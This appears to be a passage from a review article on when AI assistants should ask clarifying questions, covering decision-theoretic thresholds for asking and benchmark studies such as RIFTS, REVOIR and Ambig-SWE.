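Misunderstandings also tended to cluster. In WildChat, the probability that a user's turn signalled a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% straight after another such turn. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. A first misunderstanding may make the next one more likely, but a difficult request could also cause both, so a clarifying question at the start wouldn't necessarily have prevented the later misunderstanding.

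Shaikh and colleagues turned their findings into RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. They trained a model to predict from a request alone whether the user would go on to correct the assistant, ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or do none of these. Then they selected requests for which its predictions were confident and correct. In the test, an assistant should ask a clarifying question if the user had corrected the original assistant or asked it for clarification, and should ask a follow-up question first if the user had asked one. It should answer the remaining requests directly.

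The seven models the researchers tested averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. The models answered directly in 96% of the cases where they should have, but when they should have asked a question, they asked the right kind only 2% of the time. When the researchers used their prediction model to decide when to tell a small Llama model to ask, the Llama model's score rose to 54%. Part of that gain comes from how the test was made, because a similar prediction model had selected the questions.

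The scoring is also open to dispute. "I need to remove a heart" clearly needs a clarifying question, since it could be about surgery, a playing card or a picture. The test also counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing one, but a short list of common causes would be a good answer, and the person could then say which fits. A user's later question shows that something was still unclear after the answer they got, but a better answer might have fixed that without a clarifying question. The newest model in the test, o3-mini, dates from January 2025, so the scores may not hold for the assistants of late 2026.

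### Should assistants ask the way people do?

People seem to need only about one clarification request in every twenty turns. That rate may not be the right target for an assistant, because people can guess safely under conditions that an assistant often doesn't share.

The Minecraft architect could react as soon as the builder misplaced a block, so a wrong guess usually took one message and a few blocks to correct. A user who asks an agent to reorganise a folder may see nothing until it has finished. The human builder also had to redo the work after a bad guess, which gave them a personal reason to ask when a mistake would be tedious to fix. When a model guesses wrong, the user loses time and perhaps files, and the model has no such reason to ask unless its developers build one in through training.

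Other differences give an assistant less reason to ask. In speech, "Which one?" takes a second, and the partner can answer without stopping work. A typed question may go unread for an hour, delaying the task. An assistant can also write two drafts of a letter with little effort, where a person would ask first to avoid writing both. So the rate at which people ask for clarification could be too low for some of an assistant's tasks and too high for others.

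Madureira and Schlangen list six conditions, identified by Benotti and Blackburn, under which people ask for clarification more often: the conversation is about a task, one person gives instructions and the other follows them, the results show immediately, both people can see the results, the conversation is long, and some actions are irreversible. An agent deleting backups meets at least the first two and the last. Nothing in CoDraw was irreversible, so the fact that most drawers never asked is not a reason to let that agent guess.

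How people ask probably carries over to assistants better than how often they ask. People raise the problem straight away, point to the part they are unsure about and offer a guess that the other person can confirm in a word. If a worker asks an assistant to delete old files, "Does 'old' mean from before 2024?" is easier to answer than "What do you mean by 'old'?" But a worker who has never thought about a cutoff may accept the suggested year simply because it was offered. The assistant can reduce that risk by adding how many files the cutoff would delete.

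An assistant that follows human convention can also give a false impression. Jackson and Williams, whose work on robots Madureira and Schlangen cite, showed that asking for clarification of a command can imply a willingness to carry it out. If someone tells an assistant to delete the records an auditor has asked for, replying "Which year's?" suggests that only the year is left to settle. An assistant that isn't going to delete them should say so before asking anything.

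## When a question is worth its cost

A clarifying question takes up the user's time, but a wrong guess can take up more. At first, computer scientists judged a question by whether the user's answer would change the assistant's response. They later also considered how likely each interpretation of the request is and how serious a mistake would be.

### When every plan calls for the same response

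Early programs that inferred a user's plan usually settled on one plan and answered accordingly. Van Beek and Cohen, in *Resolving Plan Ambiguity for Cooperative Response Generation* (1991), pointed out that a remark or two may not be good grounds for choosing one plan over another. They proposed keeping all the plausible plans and checking each for faults. A plan might fail because some condition doesn't hold, its steps might conflict in time, or a better plan might exist. If all the plans have the same fault, or none has a fault, the program can respond without knowing which one the user has in mind.

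For example, a student asks an adviser whether they can switch to the other class in numerical analysis. The student may find their professor uninteresting or have a timetable clash. In both cases the answer depends only on whether the other class has space, so the adviser doesn't need to ask why the student wants to switch.

The reason does matter if the student asks, "Can I drop numerical analysis?" A student who hopes to avoid failing needs a warning that the record will show a withdrawal while failing, as in the example from Joshi and colleagues. A student with a dull professor or a timetable clash would do better to switch classes. So the program asks, "Are you trying to avoid failing the course?" If the answer is no, it recommends switching without asking which of the other two reasons applies, because the advice is the same for both.

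Choosing the right question can make a conversation much shorter. In *A Framework for Soliciting Clarification from Users During Plan Recognition*, Cohen, Schmidt and van Beek describe a student who asks whether to enrol in a certain computing course. The program starts with 40 degree plans that the student might be following. The course is a good choice under two of them, both in computing science, and the other 38 all call for the same warning about additional required courses. Asking about degree, then subject area, then department takes three questions, but the program could ask only "Do you intend to enter the department of Computing Science?" If the student says no, 38 plans remain, but the program can answer without narrowing them further.

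The alternative is to guess the user's plan and correct mistakes later. The researcher Sandra Carberry objected that long rounds of questions make a system seem obtuse. Van Beek and Cohen acknowledged this objection but replied that correcting a wrong guess is harder for the user than answering a simple question. A user who receives a reply based on the wrong plan has to work out what the program assumed and notice that it was mistaken. Some users won't notice and will follow the advice. Van Beek and Cohen presented this as a hypothesis and didn't test it on users. *From plan critiquing to clarification dialogue for cooperative response generation* (van Beek, Cohen and Schmidt, 1993) later presented a trial version for course advising.

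Their test treats every difference between responses as important. A plan that one student in a thousand might have can trigger a question, and so can a fault that would delay the student by only a minute. Van Beek and Cohen suggested that a program might consider how likely each plan is when choosing what to ask about, but left this for later research.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

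Suppose a request has two readings, and the assistant gives the likelier one a probability of *p*. Acting on the wrong reading causes a loss of *L*. Asking costs *c*, and the user's answer reliably settles the matter. The average costs are:

- acting on the likelier reading: (1 − *p*) × *L*
- asking first: *c*

The assistant should ask when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*. Rearranged, this means it should ask when

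*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

Suppose a worker asks an assistant to delete the old backups, and the assistant is 80% sure that "old" refers to the age of the files and not to the old accounting system. Answering a question would take the worker one minute. If recovering wrongly deleted files takes 30 minutes, acting without asking would lose the worker 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average. Acting would save time only if the assistant were more than about 97% sure (1 − 1/30), so it should ask.

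If the files go to a recycle bin and the worker can restore them in two minutes, acting wastes only 0.4 minutes on average, and the threshold for acting falls to 0.5. The more likely of two readings always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the assistant should act however unsure it is.

A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" ignores how much time a mistake would waste. An assistant following it would wrongly act at 95% confidence when a mistake would waste 30 minutes, and wrongly ask at 80% confidence when a mistake would waste only two.

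With more than two readings, the formula still works if every wrong reading wastes the same amount of time and one question is enough to identify the right one. The most likely reading may have a probability well below 0.5. With five equally likely readings, a guess is wrong four times in five, so even if a mistake wastes only two minutes, guessing wastes 1.6 minutes on average and a one-minute question is worth asking.

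When some mistakes are worse than others, the best choice may not be the most likely reading. Say the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the worker wants the backups deleted and a 20% chance that they want them archived. Deleting by mistake would waste 30 minutes, and archiving by mistake would waste two. On average, deleting would waste 6 minutes and archiving would waste 1.6, so a question that takes one minute is better than either. But if the worker is in a meeting and an interruption would take five minutes, the assistant should archive the files, even though it thinks the worker probably wants them deleted.

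Users also sometimes reply "whatever you think", which gives the assistant no new information about what they want. If half of all replies are like this, asking has half the benefit. For the 30-minute mistake, the confidence needed to act without asking then drops from about 97% to about 93%, so an assistant that is 80% confident should still ask.

### Doing nothing, asking or acting

An assistant that offers help without a request can act, ask, or leave the user alone. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses LookOut as an example to explain how to choose among the three. LookOut was a Microsoft research system that worked with Outlook, the company's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. It based this estimate on text patterns it had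 learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

Horvitz assigned each outcome a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The *expected utility* of an option is the average over its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

expected utility = *p* × utility if the user wants the service + (1 − *p*) × utility if they don't

He explained the method with graphs. The utilities in this table are invented to show how it works.

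| Option | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.4 |

With these numbers, doing nothing is best when the probability that the user wants the service is below 0.2, asking is best between 0.2 and 0.8, and acting is best above 0.8. Asking is never the ideal response, because the user would rather have the service straight away or be left alone, depending on what they want, but it is still the best choice in the middle range because its outcome is never very bad.

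The thresholds depend on the situation. An unrequested window is more disruptive to someone concentrating on other work. If this lowers the utility of unwanted action from 0.4 to 0, the system should act only when the probability that the user wants the action is above about 0.89. A user in a hurry loses more when a wanted service fails to appear, so offering help is worthwhile at a lower probability. Unwelcome questions can also be so annoying that asking is never worthwhile. In this example, that happens when the utility of an unwelcome question falls below about 0.47.

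LookOut had ways to make a poor guess less disruptive. If it couldn't identify the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user do the rest. If the user ignored its question, it withdrew after a wait that depended on how likely they were to want help. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long messages before turning to the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. His paper doesn't report whether people using LookOut did better with these thresholds than with simpler rules.

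### Information that changes nothing

The formula and Horvitz's thresholds both rely on the *value of information*, the expected gain in outcome from learning something before acting. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1960s. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use it to train assistants. In words, their formula is:

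value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

To calculate the first part, the assistant finds the best action for each answer the user might give, then averages the results. In the backup example with the 30-minute mistake, the question's value is 6 minutes. The assistant should ask when the value is greater than the cost.

If we set aside the burden of asking, a reliably answered question can't have negative value, because the assistant can always ignore the answer. Its value is zero when no answer would change what the assistant does, and van Beek and Cohen designed their test to detect this case.

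Many methods for choosing questions instead use *information gain*, which measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. An informative question can still be useless, as in another example from van Beek and Cohen. A cook making marinara sauce asks whether red wine would be a good choice. The sauce could be for spaghetti, fettuccine or chicken, and red wine suits all three. If the dishes are equally likely, asking which one it is would remove all uncertainty about the dish, a gain of about 1.6 bits. But the question would have no value, because the advice on wine would be the same for every answer.

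Now suppose the adviser knows that the cook's guest is a vegetarian. The question "Are you making a meat dish?" yields only about 0.9 bits and doesn't reveal which pasta the cook is using. But the answer tells the adviser whether to warn the cook, which is all the adviser needs to know. Asking which of the three dishes the cook is making would yield more information, but it wouldn't improve the advice.

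The user's purpose determines which details matter. M R and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The answer about the wood probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

### Planning several questions

An assistant that considers the value of only one question at a time can stop asking too early. For example, a telephone booking system might hear "Portland" and treat Oregon and Maine as equally likely. A wrong booking carries a penalty of 30 points, a question carries a penalty of 1, and the system mistakes one state for the other in a fifth of answers. After it hears "Oregon" once, Oregon is 80% likely, so booking immediately would carry an average penalty of 6 points.

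A second question is worth asking only if the system can follow it with a third. The second answer alone gives the system no reason to change the booking. If it is "Oregon" again, the system will book Oregon. If it is "Maine", the two answers cancel out, and Oregon is still as good a guess as Maine. But when the answers conflict, the system can ask again. If it keeps asking until one state is two answers ahead, the average additional cost is about 3.7, including the occasional wrong booking, compared with 6 if it stops after the first answer.

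A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a mathematical model for planning when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the city. The system keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possibility, and updates it after every answer. It chooses each action according to the total reward it expects over the rest of the conversation. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialog Systems* (Williams and Young, 2007) applied the model to systems that talk with their users and often mishear them.

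*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the *assistance game*, which adds an account of what the machine is trying to achieve. The person and the machine share a reward that depends on what the person wants, and at the start only the person knows what that is. The machine therefore has a reason to learn it from what the person says and does. Asking a question is one possible move, which uses up a little of the shared reward but may increase the rest.

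Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted assistance games to conversation with language models. In their version, the user makes a request, the assistant can ask a question or act, and the user may be able to correct the assistant after it acts. They note that earlier work on clarifying questions generally ended the conversation when the assistant gave its answer, so the user could not correct it.

### REVOIR: estimating the value of a question

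Finding the best plan for such a game exactly is impractical, because the assistant would have to consider every possible sequence of messages. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore created REVOIR, a method published in September 2026 that looks only one question ahead. It uses an existing language model without further training. For an ambiguous question, it works as follows:

1. The model lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR scales the scores so that they add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.
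2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve each possible intent. The average of these ratings, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of acting now.
3. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each, it writes the reply that it would expect from a user with each of the five intents. It then updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates that.
4. REVOIR subtracts the costs and asks the best question only if this comes out ahead of acting now. When the user replies, the process starts again.

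Acting can also reveal what the user wants if the user can correct a wrong answer. REVOIR therefore adds to the value of acting the value of a second attempt after a correction, multiplied by the probability that the user will need to make one. It estimates this probability from its own uncertainty about the intent, so if the most likely intent has a probability of 0.7, it assumes a 30% chance of a correction.

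Each message has a cost of 0 up to a word limit, after which the cost rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. For example, with a limit of 50 words, a 75-word reply from the user has a cost of 0.5. A short question has a cost of 0, even if it interrupts the user at a bad moment.

### Results with questions and corrections

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on the ambiguous questions in *CondAmbigQA*, the collection with the gold standard example. One language model played the user, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with limits of 100 words for the assistant's messages and 50 for the user's. The first two columns of numbers are for conversations that ended with the assistant's first answer, and the last two are for conversations in which the user could correct that answer.

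| Method | Questions | Score | Questions plus corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR with information gain | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Ask until certain enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Model decides as it reasons (ReAct) | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

The differences in score are small. A model that only had to rephrase the correct answer scored 0.619, so there was little room for improvement. ReAct, a common method in which a model writes out its reasoning before each step, scored slightly higher than REVOIR here but needed about twice as many questions and corrections. REVOIR outscored ReAct with the larger Llama-3.1-70B and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

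The information-gain version used the same method as REVOIR but measured a question's value by how much certainty it added rather than how much it improved the answer. With the highest word limits, it asked about nine questions per conversation and scored 0.536, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. Many of the extra questions therefore seem to have made the assistant more certain without improving its answer.

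When users could make corrections, REVOIR asked fewer questions. The total number of questions and corrections fell at every word limit except the lowest, where it rose slightly from 1.9 to 2.2. The total rose for all the other methods that asked questions. Asking fewer questions makes sense for short factual answers, which take little effort to read and correct, but it would make less sense if the user couldn't see the mistake or undo its effects.

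More reasoning didn't produce the same judgement. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and above the "low" setting it asked for very little clarification. Its scores improved only slightly and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer without considering whether to ask. Unlike the models in the Minecraft study, which were told to ask about anything unclear, this one had to decide for itself whether to ask.

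With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly scored higher than every interactive method, including REVOIR, once the model had more than minimal reasoning. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the model listed the actors in several versions of the film. The scoring didn't penalise answers for being long or for including other versions, so the result may overstate how much users would like such lists. But it supports giving several answers, when each is short, instead of asking a clarifying question.

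### Results in the kitchen

The second test, ADAPT, used a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant had to prepare breakfast for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of those preferences that the finished meal satisfied. Methods that learned from examples had access to the preferences of "known users" but not those of "new users."

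| Method | Known users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary prompt | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Assistant told every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

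With examples in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with 43 to 44% for the fine-tuned model, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The 56% is the fairer figure because, for known users, the examples included the full preferences of the person REVOIR was serving, so it could do well by recognising that person. The results for the other methods come from the original ADAPT study, where assistants could ask questions while cooking, whereas REVOIR had to ask all of its questions before it started.

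These gains depended on how REVOIR represented the user's preferences, as well as on comparing the value of asking and acting. In one version, REVOIR kept a list of complete user profiles and estimated how likely each one was. Without examples, this version satisfied 33 to 36% of preferences, about the same as an ordinary prompt. The score rose to between 49 and 52% when REVOIR tracked each preference separately, such as whether the user avoids dairy. This probably helps because an answer about milk can then change the estimate for dairy without forcing the assistant to choose a whole new profile.

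All of these users were language models. To check the simulation, nine people from the researchers' university read conversations from the question-answering test and judged whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where the simulated user rejected the answer. Real users might therefore correct the assistant less often than the simulated ones did. REVOIR still did well when a fifth of the simulated replies were unhelpful, such as "Just go with your best guess", but nobody has tested it with real users who are busy or undecided.

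REVOIR's one-step lookahead can also miss the value of a question that helps only in combination with another, as in the Portland example. And the method takes more computing. In the question-answering test with the small Llama model, it processed about four times as much text as ReAct, even with the lowest word limits. Its cost formula omits this computing and any time the user spends waiting.

### Objections to the calculation

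An assistant's estimate that it is 80% sure what the user means may have no sound basis. REVOIR derives its probabilities from scores that a language model assigns by judgement, and a score of 8 doesn't mean that eight out of ten such users had that intent. But the estimate often doesn't need to be exact. If a mistake wastes 30 minutes and a question takes one, the assistant should ask at either 60% or 90% confidence. Small errors near the threshold also do little harm. If the true probability is 95%, acting loses 1.5 minutes on average, only half a minute more than asking.

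Overconfidence is more serious. An assistant that reports 98% confidence but is right only 80% of the time will act and lose an average of 6 minutes, when asking would have taken one minute. Its developers can check for this by comparing its estimates with what users turned out to want. Horvitz had LookOut record whether users opened their calendars after reading a message, and learn from the results. A chatbot rarely gets such a clear signal, because users often leave without saying whether the answer was right.

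When there are no reliable probabilities, Cohen and colleagues choose the question for which a "no" would leave the fewest possible responses. In one of their examples, 17 possible degree plans call for eight different responses. The program asks first about biological sciences, because a "no" leaves only five responses, fewer than for any other subject area. This method avoids inventing probabilities, but it gives an unlikely plan as much weight as a common one.

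An assistant may also not know how much a question would bother the user or how much harm a mistake would do, because it may not know whether the user is busy or what a lost file is worth. Only the ratio between the two affects the decision, and a rough estimate is often good enough. If a mistake would waste 15 minutes instead of 30, the threshold for acting falls from about 0.97 to 0.93, and an assistant that is 80% sure should still ask. The estimate matters more when mistakes waste little time. If a mistake would waste 6 minutes but the assistant assumes 2, it will act at 80% when it should ask, though this loses only 0.2 minutes more on average than asking would.

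Users can supply some of the missing information. LookOut let them set the utilities or choose the two thresholds directly. A setting such as "ask me less often" is probably easier to use than a utility between 0 and 1, which most people would have to invent. But one setting can't suit both a draft email and a folder of customer records, so the assistant still has to judge how serious each mistake would be. The user's setting may also leave out losses to other people. The worker might be happy with fewer questions about the shared drive, while accounting would prefer that the assistant asked.

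The hardest objection is that the assistant can assign probabilities only to readings it has thought of. If it assumes that "old" refers to the files' age, it won't consider that the worker may mean the old accounting system. One response is to reserve some probability for readings it hasn't thought of. When a mistake would waste 30 minutes, an assistant that is 98% sure of one reading among those on its list would act. If it allows a 10% chance that the right reading is missing from the list, its confidence drops to about 88%, and it should ask.

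The question then has to leave room for an interpretation the assistant hasn't considered. "Before 2023 or before 2024?" might lead the worker to choose a year without mentioning the accounting system. "Which backups do you mean by old?" leaves more room, but open questions can produce vague replies. Van Beek and Cohen preferred yes-or-no questions for this reason, noting that a cook asked "What are you making?" might just say "dinner". An assistant could combine the two by asking, "Do you mean everything from before 2024, or something else?"

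REVOIR's model revises its list of readings after every reply, so it can add new ones. But if all five readings on the first list are wrong and call for the same response, a question will appear to have no value, and the assistant will act without noticing any ambiguity. The user can still catch the mistake if the assistant states its assumption and the user reads it in time.

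## Whether language models notice that something is missing

An assistant can weigh asking a question against risking a mistake only if it notices that it might be wrong. It then has to ask about the right thing and use the answer. A model can be good at one of these skills and poor at the others.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) compares how three models handled a coding request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, whether the order should be ascending or descending. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and how to handle the ID, but didn't ask about the sort order, the gap that mattered, until its third turn. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and wrote code that sorted the list by ID in ascending order.

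A model can also notice a gap without mentioning it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave models ambiguous and unambiguous questions as ordinary requests, and separately had them judge whether each question was ambiguous. The models often recognised the ambiguity when judging, but overwhelmingly answered directly when the same kind of question came as an ordinary request. Supplying relevant documents made them even less likely to ask, perhaps because a document usually supports at least one answer. Most tests record only whether the model asked, so they can't distinguish a model that missed the gap from one that noticed it and guessed.

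### Software issues with the details removed

The most detailed test of all three abilities, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), uses software repairs. It starts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports, or "issues", from 12 open-source Python projects. Human annotators had judged that these issues contained enough detail to be solved. For each issue, an agent has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes.

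The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each issue as a short summary that conveyed the general problem but left out what a programmer would need to fix it. One summary said that a method failed on a certain kind of input, for example, without naming the method. They then compared three settings:

- *Full*: the agent gets the complete issue and the developers' discussion of it, and can't ask anything.
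- *Hidden*: the agent gets only the summary and can't ask anything.
- *Interaction*: the agent gets the summary and has to ask questions. GPT-4o plays the person who reported the issue. It has the complete text and a list of the files that need changing, and replies "I don't have that information" to anything else.

Asking questions helped all six models, improving results by up to 74% over the Hidden setting, but none did as well as with the complete issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 solved up to 80% as many issues as in the Full setting, compared with 61% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4, 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1. Claude Sonnet 4 solved more issues than its predecessor when both had all the details, but only slightly more when they had a summary and could ask questions (about 42% compared with 40%).

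Because these agents had to ask, the comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed the gaps themselves. To test this, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either the complete issue or the summary and let them choose whether to ask. They also varied the instructions, telling agents to ask if anything was unclear (neutral), to check carefully before starting (moderate), or that their success depended on having all the details (strong).

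In each pair of figures in the table, the first is the percentage of summaries on which the agent failed to ask, and the second is the percentage of complete issues on which it asked needlessly.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 / 8 | 42 / 10 | 18 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 / 0 | 9 / 24 | 10 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 / 0 | 90 / 2 | 66 / 6 |
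| DeepSeek-v2 | 31 / 30 | 83 / 8 | 94 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 / 46 | 9 / 95 | 6 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4, under the strongest instructions, kept both figures below 20%. Llama missed few gaps under the stronger instructions, but only because it asked about nearly everything. DeepSeek asked less often as the instructions encouraged questions more strongly. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction that gets one model to ask sensibly will work for another.

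Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions when asking was optional, but when it was required to ask, its questions drew out more information than any other model's. To measure this, the researchers converted the text of the task into a list of numbers representing its meaning, before and after the user's answers, and calculated the distance between the two lists. Qwen scored 0.179, Claude Sonnet 4 0.171 and Llama 0.101. Qwen asked about six questions per issue, and Claude Sonnet 4 about four. The measure treats all new information as equally useful, so it can't show whether Qwen's extra questions were about anything important.

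The models also differed in what they asked. Llama tended to ask general questions, such as whether there were any workarounds, and learned little. DeepSeek asked about details of the code that the person reporting the problem often didn't know. The two Claude Sonnet models read the code first, then asked only about what they couldn't find there, such as exactly how the program misbehaved.

Qwen also used some of the answers poorly. After the user told it which files to change, it often searched the code for them again. It solved 40% of the issues for which it had obtained file locations and 48% of the rest. It may have asked for locations mainly on harder issues, so the difference doesn't prove that the answers lowered its score, but the repeated searching suggests they didn't help much. Haiku 3.5 obtained almost exactly as much information as Sonnet 3.5 but solved 27% of issues, compared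 with Sonnet's 40%. Each model's score was a similar share of its own score with complete issues, so Haiku's lower score probably comes from weaker programming ability.

### Giving the job of noticing to a second agent

A coding agent has to watch for missing information while also deciding which file to open next and working out why a test has failed. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) split the work between two agents, one that watches for missing information and one that writes the code. On an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, the split system solved 69.40% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.20% for a single agent that did both jobs.

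*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post summarising the paper's June revision, reports that the same model solved 54.80% of tasks when it couldn't ask and 70.40% when it had the full issue. If those figures are right, the split system recovered almost all of the performance lost to the missing details.

The post also reports that the split system asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks. It solved 76.9% of the tasks it didn't ask about, and an agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6%, apparently of the same tasks. By subtraction, the agent that couldn't ask must have solved about 44% of the remaining tasks, while the split system solved 66% of them. The split system seems to have asked mostly where the summary wasn't enough. With another model, Kimi K2.6, it asked questions on 87% of tasks and averaged nearly nine questions on each, compared with about three for Claude.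 It solved 69.40% of tasks overall with either model, so the extra questions would mostly have been a burden on the user.

Some of the advantage may come from the extra computing that a second agent presumably needs to read everything the first one does, rather than from the division of labour. *CONTRA* (2026), published in October, describes both Edwards and Schuster's method and plain instructions to ask as often missing necessary questions.

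### Research questions without their limits

A failed test at least tells a coding agent that something is wrong, but a research report has no such test.

Wen and colleagues classified the details that the three junior researchers added when they rephrased their questions. In 45% of the 176 revisions, the original question lacked a limit on its scope, such as a period, a place or a group of people. In 37% it lacked a precise technical term, and in 33% a preference, such as the criteria for a comparison. About a fifth of the original questions lacked more than one of these.

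The team then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from complete questions in three existing collections, and two of the researchers checked the results. To test whether the rewritten questions looked natural, the team applied the same procedure to the junior researchers' final questions and paired each result with the question the researcher had originally typed. GPT-4o picked out the machine-written question 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, little better than guessing.

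On ResearchQA, one of the three collections, reports by the agent DR Tulu scored an average of 0.79 for covering what the complete question asked for. The average was 0.62 when the limits on scope were removed, 0.57 when vague words replaced technical terms, and 0.29 when everything was removed. The other two agents also lost 60 to 65% of their score when everything was removed.

One question was about the benefits and risks of an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of the operation, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The sources may well have supported every claim in the report, but it would have been of little use to a throat surgeon.

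The researchers also classified how the agents reacted. The table covers questions with every type of detail removed, and each range runs from the lowest to the highest figure across the three collections.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

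The agents' instructions did not mention that a question might be incomplete. When only one type of detail was removed, the agents asked for clarification in fewer than one case in ten.

The models noticed vague terms more often than missing limits. On ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 asked a question or stated an assumption in about 20% of cases with a vague term and 7% of cases with a missing limit. The figures were 16% and 7% for DR Tulu, and 7% and 3% for Tongyi. A question about "a fungus" sounds incomplete, but a question about a drug for bleeding sounds complete even with the location of the bleeding removed. Missing limits harmed the reports nearly as much as vague terms did, so how incomplete a question sounds is a poor guide to how much the missing information affects the report.

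Stating an assumption wasn't associated with better reports, and the study can't show whether asking would have helped, because the agents had no one to ask. Some omissions also did no harm, so an agent that showed no sign of noticing them did nothing wrong. When the researchers replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" in a question about purifying biogas, DR Tulu still discussed the right materials, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

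### Finding out what a vague user wants

Models that do ask may still not find out what they need. In Dai, He and colleagues (2026), *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, a simulated user opens with something like "I need something to keep him busy" when they want a particular toy excavator. The model can talk with the user for up to 15 turns and then ranks 15 possible tasks, one of which is right, so a random guess would succeed about 7% of the time.

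Researchers tested 14 models on shopping, professional work and command-line tasks. When the opening requests were vaguest, the models ranked the right task first in an average of 22% of shopping conversations, 28% of professional work conversations and 32% of command-line conversations. The same models did well at the shopping task itself when told which product the user wanted.

Fifty people also took the assistant's place and identified the right product 48% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 22 to 32%, because they handled only shopping requests, for just five products, from users whose opening request was more specific. On the same five products, the typical model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%. With so few conversations, the gap between people and GLM-5.1 could easily be chance, though the gap between people and the typical model is less likely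 to be. The results also varied a lot by product. Half of the models found the right dog treats every time, while people found them only two times in three. People did much better with antacids and wellington boots.

Dai and colleagues then had the models guess the product from transcripts of conversations that people had conducted. The median score rose from about 25% to 49.5%, so the models could often work out what a user wanted from a good conversation but were poor at conducting one themselves.

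Some models stopped asking questions too soon. In the conversations with the vaguest openings, GPT-5.4 stopped after one or two turns on average, whatever the type of task. But persistence alone didn't help much. The small Qwen3.5-9B asked questions for six to nine turns and still chose the right product only 16% of the time. All the models ran with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible, which may have hurt their performance. In the REVOIR experiments, though, more reasoning didn't lead GPT-5.4-mini to ask more.

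A simulated user is a reasonable stand-in here for people who already know which product they want. When Dai and colleagues replaced it with such people for three of the models, the models' accuracy was almost the same (40.9% with people, 42.0% with the simulation). The comparison did not test whether the simulation also represents users who are still deciding.

### Ways to detect a gap

The simplest method is to add an instruction such as "Before you start, list anything you would need to know", or to have the model rate its confidence and consult the user when the rating is low. This works with any model and requires few resources. However, *Ambig-SWE* shows that the results depend heavily on the wording, and a model's confidence can be misleading. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the largest Qwen3.5 model ranked the right task higher than the smallest did. But on command-line tasks, it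 was also confident and wrong at the end of 17.9% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for the smallest.

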